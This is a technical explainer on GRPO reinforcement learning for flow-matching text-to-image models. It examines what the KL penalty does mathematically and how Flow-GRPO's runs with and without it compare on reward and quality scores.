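# Keeping or dropping the KL penalty in GRPO training of flow-matching image generators

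## How flow-matching generators are trained on rewards

Flow matching is a method for training neural networks to turn random noise into images or video. The text-to-image generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 use it. Even after pretraining on a very large collection of captioned images, such generators still miscount objects, place them on the wrong side of each other, and misspell words on signs. Since 2025, researchers have tried to correct these errors with reinforcement learning. They have the generator produce a batch of images, score each one automatically, and adjust the network to make images like the high-scoring ones more likely.

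The score only approximates what people want from a picture, and training can raise it in ways nobody wants. One guard against this is a penalty on drifting away from the pretrained generator, or base model. The penalty is usually called the KL term, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, two training methods from May 2025, adapt GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek first used on language models. Flow-GRPO includes the KL penalty, while DanceGRPO and some later methods omit it.

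### From noise to image

Training starts from a real image $x_0$ and a sheet of pure random noise $x_1$ of the same size. For a time $t$ between 0 and 1, the two blend along a straight line:

$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

At $t=0$ this is the clean image and at $t=1$ it is all noise. The direction of travel along the line, $x_1-x_0$, is the velocity. The network sees only the blend, the time and the text prompt, and it learns to predict that velocity by minimising the squared error between its output $v_\theta(x_t,t)$ and $x_1-x_0$. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as turning image generation into ordinary supervised regression. (They run the clock the other way, with noise at $t=0$, as many papers do.)

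Many different pairs of image and noise can pass through the same blended point, so the network learns the best prediction there, which is the average of their velocities. *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) explains that because of this averaging, even a perfect network would generate images along curved paths, although every training line was straight.

To make an image, the sampler draws fresh noise at $t=1$ and follows the velocity backwards in small steps of size $h$:

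$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

Because the paths curve, large steps miss them, so good images take a fair number of small steps. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) uses forty for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The rule is deterministic, so the starting noise determines the image.

### Why training needs a random sampler

The deterministic rule is a problem for reinforcement learning. *CrystalGRPO* (2026), a paper on generating crystal structures, explains that GRPO needs samples that differ from one another and the probability of each step that produced them. Under the deterministic rule, a step has only one possible outcome. If training changes the network slightly, the old step becomes impossible under the new network, so GRPO can't usefully compare the step's probability before and after the change. Liu and colleagues add that other ways of getting a probability from a deterministic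 flow take a lot of computation.

The fix is an SDE sampler, so called because it follows a stochastic differential equation, which has a noise term. Its form comes from a small piece of algebra. Adding $(1-t)(x_1-x_0)$ to the blend $x_t$ gives back exactly $x_1$, so a network that predicts the velocity also supplies an estimate of the noise in the current picture:

$$\hat n = x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t,t)$$

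The SDE sampler uses that estimate at every step:

$$x_{t-h}=x_t-h\left[v_\theta(x_t,t)+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\,\hat n\right]+\sigma_t\sqrt{h}\;\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh Gaussian noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its strength. The sampler takes the ordinary step, removes a little more of the estimated noise, and adds new noise. When $\sigma_t=0$, the sampler is deterministic again.

Fresh noise on its own would spread the samples out, while the extra noise removal pushes them back towards the regions where samples are dense. Liu and colleagues use the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the distribution changes over time, to choose the amount of removal that makes the two effects cancel. This gives the factor $\sigma_t^2/2$. At each time $t$, the half-finished images then have the same distribution as under the deterministic sampler, though any single image takes a different path.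 *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) notes that the SDE sampler adds randomness along the way, whereas all the randomness in the deterministic sampler comes from the starting noise.

The distributions match exactly only in the limit of very small steps, and only if the velocity is the true average for the data. The base model approximates that average, and reward training then moves the network away from it. *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* (2025) gives a formula for the noise left after each step and shows that the noise level is wrong in both Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO. With Flow-GRPO's noise setting and ten equal steps, the formula gives a noise level of about 0.87 after the step from $t=0.9$, when the blend should have 0.80. With forty steps, it gives 0.879 instead of 0.875. *Precise* (2026)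 also finds excess noise and traces it to the step rule, which ignores how the new noise changes the velocity within the step.

Liu and colleagues could not tell forty-step SDE images from deterministic ones by eye, but at ten steps colours drifted and fine detail blurred. They still train on ten-step images because training runs more than four times faster and reaches the same reward. The images scored during training are therefore rougher than the ones users will get.

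Flow-GRPO sets the noise strength to $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where $a$ is a tunable constant set to 0.7. At $a=0.1$ the samples varied too little and the reward rose slowly. With far too much noise, the images degraded so badly that every reward was zero and training failed. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) derives the same kind of sampler and gives every image in a group the same starting noise, so all the variety within a group comes from noise added during sampling.

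### GRPO, step by step

Training goes in rounds. At the start of a round the current network is copied, and this copy, the rollout policy, generates a group of $G$ images for each prompt (24 in Flow-GRPO). A reward function scores the finished images. Each reward $R_i$ then becomes a group-relative advantage:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Older methods such as PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) usually train a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

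Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes" and the group has four images, invented for this example. Under Flow-GRPO's counting rule, each image's reward is one minus its counting error as a fraction of the four giraffes requested.

| Image | Giraffes | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| B | 4 | 1.00 | +0.25 | +0.82 |
| C | 3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
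| D | 1 | 0.25 | −0.50 | −1.63 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation (dividing by four) is 0.306. Training will make the steps that produced A and B more likely and those that produced D less likely. It will neither reinforce nor discourage the steps that produced C, although C is a decent attempt.

If a smoother reward had given the four images 0.751, 0.751, 0.750 and 0.748, the advantages would be exactly the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the differences. A group of images with nearly identical rewards therefore pushes the network as hard as a group with one obvious failure. If those tiny differences are only noise in the reward function, GRPO trains on the noise.

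Only the finished image has a score, so every sampling step that produced it gets the same advantage. This is crude, since early steps settle the layout and late steps settle the detail. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in the line of work that Flow-GRPO started. One of the main branches of that work looks for better ways to assign credit among the steps.

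The update itself compares two probabilities for each recorded step. Under the SDE sampler a step is a draw from a Gaussian whose centre $\mu$ the network determines and whose width is fixed, so the ratio of the new probability to the old one is easy to compute:

$$r_t^i=\exp\left(\frac{\|x_{t-h}-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2-\|x_{t-h}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}\right)$$

The ratio is above 1 when the updated network's centre lies nearer than the rollout policy's to the point where the sampler actually landed. GRPO then maximises the average, over images and steps, of

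$$\min\left(r_t^i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_t^i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_i\right)$$

where "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Take $\varepsilon=0.2$ and image A. If the update has made one of its steps 1.3 times as likely, the unclipped product is 1.06 and the clipped one 0.98. The minimum is 0.98, and it stays there however much further the ratio climbs, so nothing is left to gain from pushing that step harder. Image D works in reverse: below a ratio of 0.8 there is no more credit for making its steps rarer. But if an update makes one of D's steps *more* likely, the minimum picks the unclipped value and the full cost stands. Clipping caps the gain from a move in the right direction and never softens the loss from a wrong one.

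Clipping discourages the network from moving far from the rollout policy. In Xue and colleagues' algorithm, the current network becomes the rollout policy at the start of every round. Clipping therefore discourages a large change within one round, but it does not limit the total change from small steps over a few thousand rounds.

### The extra piece

DanceGRPO's objective stops there. Flow-GRPO's has one more term inside the average:

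$$\mathcal J(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac1T\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(r_t^i\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_t^i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

$T$ is the number of sampling steps, $\pi_\theta$ is the current network's sampling step, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's step from the same partially denoised image. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between the two steps, which for Gaussians of equal width depends only on the distance between their centres. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly that distance is penalized, and setting $\beta=0$ gives a KL-free method.

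The base model stays fixed during training, while the rollout policy changes. The advantages carry no information about how far the network has moved from the base model, so only the KL term in this objective measures the total drift since training began.

### The rewards, and the checks on them

The proxy reward is the score that training raises. To check whether a higher proxy reward means better images, researchers also compute gold scores, which are not used in training. Despite the name, gold scores in this literature nearly always come from automatic predictors too.

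| Score | What it measures | Use in the 2025 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval | An object detector checks counts, colours and positions against the prompt | Proxy reward, Flow-GRPO |
| Text rendering | One minus the share of characters that need correcting in the requested text | Proxy reward, Flow-GRPO |
| PickScore | Predicts which of two images for the same prompt people prefer | Proxy reward, Flow-GRPO |
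| HPS-v2.1 | Human Preference Score: visual appeal, from a model tuned on human ratings | Proxy reward, DanceGRPO |
| Aesthetic score | A linear model on image features that predicts human ratings of beauty | Gold score, Flow-GRPO |
| DeQA | A language-model-based judge of distortion, damaged texture and similar defects | Gold score, Flow-GRPO |
| ImageReward | Human preference, covering match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | Gold score, Flow-GRPO |
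| UnifiedReward | Human preference, from a model that covers image understanding as well as generation | Gold score, Flow-GRPO |

Flow-GRPO computes its gold scores on images generated from DrawBench prompts, which are varied, unlike the templated prompts used in GenEval and text-rendering training. It also uses PickScore as a gold score for runs trained on a different reward.

Reward hacking is a rise in the proxy reward that comes with worse or less varied images. *Learning What to Trust* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX with plain GRPO on HPS and left out the KL term, citing DanceGRPO as justification. HPS rose from 0.240 to 0.256, while PickScore fell from 0.227 to 0.224 and ImageReward fell from 1.15 to 1.06. Judging by these scores, this is a mild case of reward hacking. There was no matching run with the penalty, so the result cannot be attributed to leaving it out.

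Gold scores also miss some flaws. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward all learn from human preferences, so they may miss the same ones. Every score in the table also rates one image at a time, so a generator could produce nearly the same image every time for a given prompt without lowering any of its scores. The loss of variety would be visible only when comparing the images with each other.

### The same split in 2023

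Both keeping and dropping the KL penalty predate 2025. Two papers from May 2023 applied reinforcement learning to diffusion models, one with the penalty and one without. Diffusion models are older relatives of flow-matching models, and their usual samplers already add noise at each step.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimization). Its objective is only the expected reward, with clipping against the previous version of the network. One of the rewards they trained on was the aesthetic score, which is a gold score in Flow-GRPO. It turned a model that made naturalistic animal pictures into one that made artistic drawings. Whether that counts as hacking depends on what one wanted from the model. Black and colleagues left to future work the study of over-optimisation, in which a model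 strays too far from its original distribution to be useful. DDPO therefore shows that training can run without a KL penalty, but it did not test whether a penalty helps.

In *DPOK*, Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023) included the KL penalty because they worried that a model trained on reward alone would overfit to the reward and lose skill it had from pretraining. The divergence between the finished images of the trained and pretrained models cannot be computed directly, so they penalised the sum of the divergences at the individual sampling steps, which they proved is never smaller. They also compared training with and without the penalty on a single prompt, "A green colored rabbit". The model could produce over-saturated colours and unnatural shapes without the penalty, while both ImageReward (here the proxy) and the aesthetic score were high with it. With one prompt and fifty images per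 model, this comparison is weak evidence about other set-ups.

Two years later, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO also differed on whether to keep the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues kept it in Flow-GRPO, setting its weight $\beta$ to 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore. Xue and colleagues dropped it from DanceGRPO by default after seeing little difference in performance without it.

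## What the KL term does in the equations

From the same half-finished image $x_t$, the trained network and the base model each define a Gaussian for the next one. The two Gaussians have the same width, $\sigma_t\sqrt h$, and different centres, $\mu_\theta$ and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$. Their KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, over draws $x$ from the trained network's Gaussian:

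$$D_{\text{KL}}=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|x-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|x-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}\right]$$

Each draw lands at $\mu_\theta$ plus noise. On average the noise adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it cancels:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac{\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2h}$$

Both centres start from the same $x_t$, so they differ only because the two networks predict different velocities. In the SDE rule the velocity appears twice, once directly and once inside the noise estimate $\hat n$, which contains $(1-t)v$. Collecting the two gives

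$$\mu_\theta-\mu_{\text{ref}}=-h\left(1+\frac{\sigma_t^2(1-t)}{2t}\right)(v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}})$$

Substituting this into the divergence gives the closed form that Liu and colleagues use in Flow-GRPO:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac h2\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{\sigma_t}\right)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

With Flow-GRPO's noise, $\sigma_t=a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, it simplifies further:

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\frac h2\left(\frac a2+\frac1a\right)^2\frac{1-t}{t}\,\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2$$

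The penalty is therefore a squared distance between two velocity predictions, multiplied by a weight that depends on the time.

### Light on layout, heavy on detail

With this noise schedule, the factor in the centre difference is $1+a^2/2$ at every $t$. A velocity difference of a given size therefore moves the centre equally far at every step, and the KL term depends on time only through the division by the noise variance. The same shift hardly changes the distribution at early steps, where the added noise is large, but changes it a great deal at late steps, where the noise is small.

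The figures below are arithmetic from the formula, with $a=0.7$ and ten even steps, so $h=0.1$.

| Time at start of step | Noise added (standard deviation) | Weight on the squared velocity difference | Velocity difference that costs one unit of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.018 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.63 | 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.42 | 0.84 |

The KL penalty on the same velocity difference is 81 times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. The term therefore keeps fine detail, which the late steps determine, close to the base model and constrains the layout much less.

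Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DiverseGRPO* that this weighting is backwards, because the penalty is weakest in the steps that determine how varied the images will be and hinders harmless refinement at the end. They generated images that shared their first few denoising steps and then diverged, and measured how similar the results were. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the change in diversity. This shows where variety arises in sampling, but it doesn't show that reward training destroys variety at those same steps, though that seems a reasonable guess.

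The 81-fold range also overstates the imbalance, because noise weakens the reward's gradient too. *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes the divergence as $\tfrac12G^2\|\Delta v\|^2$, where $\Delta v$ is the change in velocity and $G$ collects everything that depends on the step. The reward's gradient with respect to the velocity scales with $G$, and the penalty's gradient scales with $G^2\Delta v$. The two balance at a velocity difference proportional to $1/G$, which is nine times larger at $t=0.9$ than at $t=0.1$, the same ratio as between the top and bottom entries in the table's last column. This calculation assumes that the reward signal is equally strong at every step, which it probably isn't.

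Real training departs from the table in several ways:

- Flow-GRPO does not train the last step, as Lee, Kim and Choi (2026), in *CANDOR*, note. On ten even steps that removes the row for $t=0.1$ and leaves a 36-fold range between $t=0.9$ and $t=0.2$.
- At $t=1$ the noise formula gives infinity, so the implementation that Wu and colleagues describe substitutes a finite value. The weight on the first step then comes to about 0.010.
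- Some implementations cap the noise. With the cap of 0.45 that Wu and colleagues use for their Flow-GRPO baseline, the weight at $t=0.9$ rises from 0.018 to 0.031.
- Many samplers use uneven steps. Shorter steps near $t=1$ and longer ones near $t=0$ would widen the range, since the weight is proportional to $h$.

In Lee and colleagues' runs, the loss covers only the last six of the nine trainable steps. The network uses the same parameters at every step, so training on those six can also change the velocities it predicts at early steps, where the loss has no KL penalty.

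### Distance from the last round, distance from the base model

The drift that clipping allows can add up quickly. Suppose each round moves the velocity by a small amount $\delta$ in the same direction, and let $w$ be the weight from the table. The divergence from the previous round is $w\delta^2$ in each round, but the divergence from the base model after $N$ rounds is $wN^2\delta^2$. After a thousand rounds, that is a million times the per-round divergence. If the moves pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the total would be about a thousand times the per-round divergence.

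Clipping is also looser within a round than its settings suggest. Wu and colleagues follow Flow-GRPO in averaging the log-probability over every number in the latent, the compressed representation in which the generator works. The loss therefore clips the true ratio raised to the power $1/D$, where $D$ is the count of those numbers. For a 512-pixel image in Stable Diffusion 3.5, $D$ is 65,536. *DiverseGRPO* sets the clipping range to $10^{-4}$, which puts the upper limit on the averaged ratio at 1.0001. On a latent of that size, this limit corresponds to a true ratio of about 700, even though the range looks far stricter than the 0.2 in the giraffe example.

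The KL term pulls the model back towards the base model with a strength proportional to how far it has drifted. The push from the reward does not fade as the rewards in a group get closer together, because the normalized advantages stay the same size. With the penalty, drift stops roughly where the pull and the push are equal. With $\beta=0$ there is no such point, so the model keeps changing until the rewards within each group are exactly equal, the learning rate reaches zero, or the run ends.

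*JKO-GRPO* (Kwon, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a method for robot control, sets $\beta=0$ and instead penalizes how far each sampled action moves. It keeps the clipping because this penalty does not limit how far the likelihood ratios drift. Each round, the penalty and the clipping are both measured from the latest rollout policy, not from the original model.

### Where training would end up

The penalised objective has an exact optimum if one ignores the sampler and considers only the distribution $p$ of finished images for a single prompt. The goal is then to maximise $\mathbb E_p[R]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})$. Define

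$$p^*(x)=\frac1Z\,p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb E_p[R]-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})=\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $p$, and a divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $p=p^*$. Here $p^*$ is the base model's distribution with each image reweighted by $\exp(R/\beta)$.

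For the giraffe prompt, suppose the base model draws four giraffes in half its images, three in a quarter and one in a quarter. These images earn rewards of 1.00, 0.75 and 0.25 respectively.

| | Four giraffes | Three | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 61.5% | 24.0% | 14.5% |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 82.7% | 15.2% | 2.1% |
| Optimum at β = 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

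At any positive $\beta$, the optimum preserves the base model's relative frequencies among images with equal rewards. If a third of the base model's four-giraffe pictures are night scenes, so are a third of the four-giraffe pictures at the optimum. At $\beta=0$, any mixture of four-giraffe pictures is optimal, including the same picture every time. A reward like PickScore hardly ever gives exact ties, so without the KL term the optimum is to generate only the highest-scoring image.

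*DiverseGRPO* contains a small model of how training gets there. It divides the images for a prompt into $K$ kinds, such as different compositions or styles, where kind $k$ has share $w_k$ and average reward $\bar r_k$. The shares change according to

$$\frac{dw_k}{d\tau}=w_k\left(\bar r_k-\sum_jw_j\bar r_j\right)$$

Kinds with above-average rewards grow and the rest shrink, until only the best remains. Tied kinds would keep their proportions, so the model explains collapse better for preference scores than for counting rewards. After training time $\tau$, each kind's share is exactly proportional to $w_k(0)\exp(\bar r_k\tau)$. This is the penalised optimum at $\beta=1/\tau$, with average rewards in place of individual ones. So in this idealised picture, training without the penalty and stopping early gives the same result as training with it.

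Liu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about real networks from their training curves, which the next section covers. A likely reason is that training in the model is pure reweighting, which changes how probable each sample is without moving the samples. Kwon and colleagues describe clipped and KL-penalised updates the same way. But a neural network can't reweight images one at a time. An update that makes one image more likely also changes the network's predictions for every other image and prompt that depends on the same parameters, and these side effects may differ between the two kinds of training.

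### Why the optimum is only a rough guide

Because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, the penalty's weight relative to the raw reward is $\beta$ times that deviation. A $\beta$ of 0.04 is equivalent to a weight of 0.012 on the raw reward scale in the giraffe group, where the standard deviation is 0.306, and to 0.00005 in the nearly tied group from the previous section, where rewards ran from 0.748 to 0.751. As training succeeds and the images in a group score more alike, the standard deviation falls and the optimum moves further from the base model.

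The sampler causes a second problem. Training penalises the divergence at each step, and every path begins from random noise that training can't change. The optimum therefore reweights only among images reachable from the same starting noise. If half the starting noises always led to four giraffes and the other half always to three, reweighting could not change those proportions, however small $\beta$ was.

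*Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) calls this the initial-value bias. The noise schedule $\sigma_t^2=2\eta_t$ removes the bias and gives the reweighted distribution exactly. This is the "memoryless" schedule, under which the finished image is independent of its starting noise. It comes from *Adjoint Matching* (2024), a reward-training method that uses gradients of the reward instead of sampling and scoring.

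For the straight-line blend that Flow-GRPO uses, the memoryless schedule is $\sigma_t^2=2t/(1-t)$, or $a=\sqrt2\approx1.41$. This follows from a noising process, described by Wu and colleagues, that gradually turns an image into noise until no trace of the image remains at $t=1$. The process adds variance at a rate of $2t/(1-t)$, and the sampler has to match that rate. Flow-GRPO's $a=0.7$ gives about a quarter of that variance.

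The effect of the noise also depends on step size. Flow-GRPO's noise grows without limit as $t$ approaches 1, so even $a=0.7$ would erase the starting noise if sampling used infinitely many tiny steps, but ten steps are too few to do so. A memoryless first step would keep none of the starting noise, whereas Wu and colleagues' formula gives a coefficient of 0.655 on it for the first of ten even steps, with fresh noise of standard deviation 0.7 added.

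Two further gaps come from the loss itself. First, an early step affects which half-finished images the later steps start from, and so how large the later penalties are. The full objective accounts for this effect, but Flow-GRPO's loss doesn't, because its advantages contain only rewards and it evaluates each divergence at the image the sampler recorded. Second, each step must remain a Gaussian of fixed width, whereas reweighting a Gaussian by $\exp(R/\beta)$ usually gives some other shape. This difference vanishes when the steps are very short, but it may not when there are only ten.

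Liu and colleagues tuned $\beta$ until the divergence stayed small and nearly constant during training, rather than deriving it from this theory.

### Why β does not carry over between papers

Flow-GRPO sets $\beta$ as high as 0.04, over a hundred times the $3\times10^{-4}$ that Wu and colleagues use. This ratio doesn't measure how strongly the two methods restrain the model relative to each other, because the two coefficients multiply different quantities and are weighed against rewards of different scales.

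The scale of the reward depends on which standard deviation the code divides by. Flow-GRPO's paper gives the group's own. Lee and colleagues report that its implementation uses the standard deviation of the whole batch, and Wu and colleagues divide by the largest group's. Suppose a batch held just the giraffe group and the nearly tied group. The best image in each would get these advantages:

| Reward divided by | Best image, giraffe group | Best image, nearly tied group |
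|---|---|---|
| Its own group's standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The whole batch's (0.217) | 1.15 | 0.005 |
| The largest group's (0.306) | 0.82 | 0.003 |

With the batch's or the largest group's standard deviation, the nearly tied group barely pushes the network, and the KL term dominates for that prompt. How strongly the same $\beta$ restrains the network therefore varies by prompt and depends on which standard deviation the code uses. Batch-wide scaling also avoids amplifying the tiny differences within a single converged group, although the problem returns if every group in the batch converges.

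The code can also either sum the squared distance over the latent or average it. For a latent of 65,536 numbers, averaging makes the KL term 65,536 times smaller. If the code averages the log-probabilities too, as Wu and colleagues do, the reward and KL gradients shrink by the same factor at the start of each round, so the balance between reward and penalty is the same as if it had summed both. If it averages only one of them, the balance at that point shifts by a factor of 65,536.

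The KL penalty also depends on the noise level $a$, through the factor $(a/2+1/a)^2$. This factor has a minimum of 2 at $a=\sqrt2$. It is 3.2 at $a=0.7$ and 12.1 at $a=0.3$, the level Wu and colleagues use for their Flow-GRPO video baseline. Lowering $a$ from 0.7 to 0.3 makes the penalty almost four times stronger for the same change in the velocity.

Wu and colleagues multiply the KL term by a weight proportional to $1/G^2$. This cancels the term's dependence on time, so a given velocity difference incurs the same penalty at every step. Comparing how strongly different papers restrain the model would require measuring each model's distance from the base model at the end of training, in the same units, rather than comparing values of $\beta$.

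### The cost of a second network

Computing the KL term requires the base model's velocity prediction, which takes an extra forward pass through that model for every penalised step of every image.

Counting network passes gives a rough estimate of how much compute the KL term adds. Each trained step needs one forward and one backward pass through the current network to get the gradient. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, the step takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and the KL term raises this to four. Sampling the image in ten steps takes another ten. In a set-up like Lee and colleagues', with six trained steps, the KL term raises the total per image from 28 to 34, or by about a fifth. Including the reward model would make this share smaller. Liu, Huang and colleagues also observe that penalising more steps takes more compute, with limited gains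 in diversity.

The memory needed to compute the KL term depends on how many of the network's parameters are trained. Flow-GRPO trains only LoRA weights, a small set of parameters added to a frozen network, so switching them off recovers the base model without storing a second copy. Wu and colleagues train every parameter of a four-step version of Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters. A separate frozen copy of a network that size takes about 40 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

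The KL penalty adds a fifth more computation per round, which is modest. The larger drawback may be that a model trained with the penalty needs more rounds to reach the same reward, but this would need to be measured.

### Whether the distance matches what people see

The closed form gives a distance between velocity predictions, and nothing in the derivation connects that distance to how an image looks.

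At $\beta=0.04$, a gain of one standard deviation in reward offsets 25 units of KL, summed over the steps. With the weights above and the last step untrained, a squared velocity difference of about 15 at each step adds up to those 25 units. Spread evenly over the latent's 65,536 numbers, that difference changes each by about 0.015, which could well be invisible. Concentrated in one per cent of them, it changes each by about 0.15, which could perhaps warp a hand or smear a face. The penalty is the same in both cases, and it is the same whether the change corrects a misspelt sign or introduces the misspelling. Wherever the base model makes mistakes, the KL term pulls the trained model back towards them.

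A similar calculation applies to variety. If the trained model kept only a tenth of the images the base model produces for a prompt, in their original proportions, the divergence would be $\log 10$, or 2.3 units. At $\beta=0.04$, the resulting penalty is less than a tenth of one standard deviation of reward. Keeping one image in a million would bring a penalty of about half a standard deviation. The penalty becomes large only if the model collapses much further, onto near-copies of one picture. Based on the ideal optimum alone, the term should therefore prevent near-duplicates but tolerate a considerable loss of variety.

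Real networks may not lose variety in such a simple way. If narrowing the range of images also forces large changes in velocity elsewhere, the penalty will discourage it more strongly than these figures suggest. The penalty will also do little to prevent a change that people find ugly if it needs only a small change in velocity. Checking either possibility requires images from trained models.

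## Flow-GRPO's comparison of runs with and without the term

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on each of three rewards (GenEval, text rendering and PickScore), once with the KL term and once without it. The other GRPO settings were the same in every run. The penalised runs used a β of 0.04 for GenEval and text rendering and 0.01 for PickScore. The paper has no results for any other positive β, so each pair of runs compares one tuned penalty with no penalty.

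Every trained model then generated images for two sets of prompts. The first resembled the training prompts and was used to measure the trained reward. To keep the test fair, Liu and colleagues deleted GenEval training prompts that differed from a test prompt only in the order of the objects. For text rendering, GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts and another 1,000 for testing. The second set was DrawBench, which was used for the five quality and preference scores on the right of this table.

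| Run | Trained reward | Aesthetic | DeQA | ImageReward | PickScore | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GenEval 0.63, text 0.59, PickScore 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 | 22.34 | 3.33 |
| GenEval, no KL term | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 21.16 | 2.94 |
| GenEval, with KL term | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 22.37 | 3.51 |
| Text, no KL term | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 21.79 | 3.15 |
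| Text, with KL term | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 22.44 | 3.42 |
| PickScore, no KL term | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 23.56 | 3.57 |
| PickScore, with KL term | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 23.53 | 3.66 |

The GenEval runs with and without the KL penalty tie on the trained reward but differ on the other metrics. Without the penalty, DeQA, which measures distortion and damaged texture, drops from 4.07 to 2.77, and ImageReward halves. With it, DeQA barely changes and ImageReward rises. The KL-free GenEval run also loses 1.18 points of PickScore on DrawBench, about as much as the model gains (1.22) from KL-free training on PickScore itself.

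The penalised GenEval run beats the base model on ImageReward and UnifiedReward. ImageReward scores reflect how well a picture matches its prompt, so a model that has improved at counting and placing objects should score higher. The only visible decline is in the aesthetic score, which falls from 5.39 to 5.25.

Text rendering shows the same pattern with smaller declines. Without the KL term, DeQA falls to 3.66 and ImageReward to 0.58. With it, both stay level or improve, but the text score is one point lower.

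Flow-GRPO's PickScore results give little reason to keep the KL penalty. The run without it scores slightly higher on PickScore, the reward used for training, and clearly higher on aesthetics, while the run with it scores slightly higher on DeQA, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. Both runs beat the base model on every metric.

Liu and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds, so the table has no error bars. The DeQA gap of 1.24 on GenEval is still very unlikely to be due to chance, but repeating the PickScore runs could easily reverse several of the differences.

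### How images decay while the score climbs

GenEval's reward depends only on what an object detector finds. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes how Flow-GRPO's released code computes it. For a prompt about position, an image earns 1 if each object appears once in the requested arrangement, 0.75 if both objects appear in a different arrangement, and a third if one is missing or doubled. Background, lighting and texture aren't scored. A sharp photograph and a smeared one with the same detected objects get the same advantage, so training reinforces the steps that produced them equally.

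This explains why the reward doesn't stop the decay, but not what causes it. One possible cause is that every update also affects other images, and most changes to a network that already makes realistic pictures will make them less realistic. Another is that some changes that make images uglier also raise the reward, because a detector probably finds an object more easily against an empty background.

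Zhang and Liu's images suggest that the second cause is at least partly responsible. They used the GenEval checkpoints that Liu and colleagues had released to generate 32 images for each of the 553 official GenEval prompts. Without the KL term, every image had the same pale background, and changing the starting noise barely changed the composition. The checkpoint trained with the penalty did this to a lesser degree on position prompts, where it drew the two objects apart on a plain background in much the same layout each time. Zhang and Liu didn't test the explanation directly, for instance by scoring the images with a different detector, so it remains a guess.

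Even a model that already scores 0.95 gets strong updates from its rare mistakes. Suppose 23 of the 24 images in a group are perfect and one fails. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the failure an advantage of −4.8 and each of the others +0.2, whether the failure was a missing object or a slightly wrong count. The batch-wide standard deviation gives about the same figures if one image in 24 fails across the whole batch. Without the KL term, nothing in the loss counteracts the side effects of these updates.

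### The same average on different prompts

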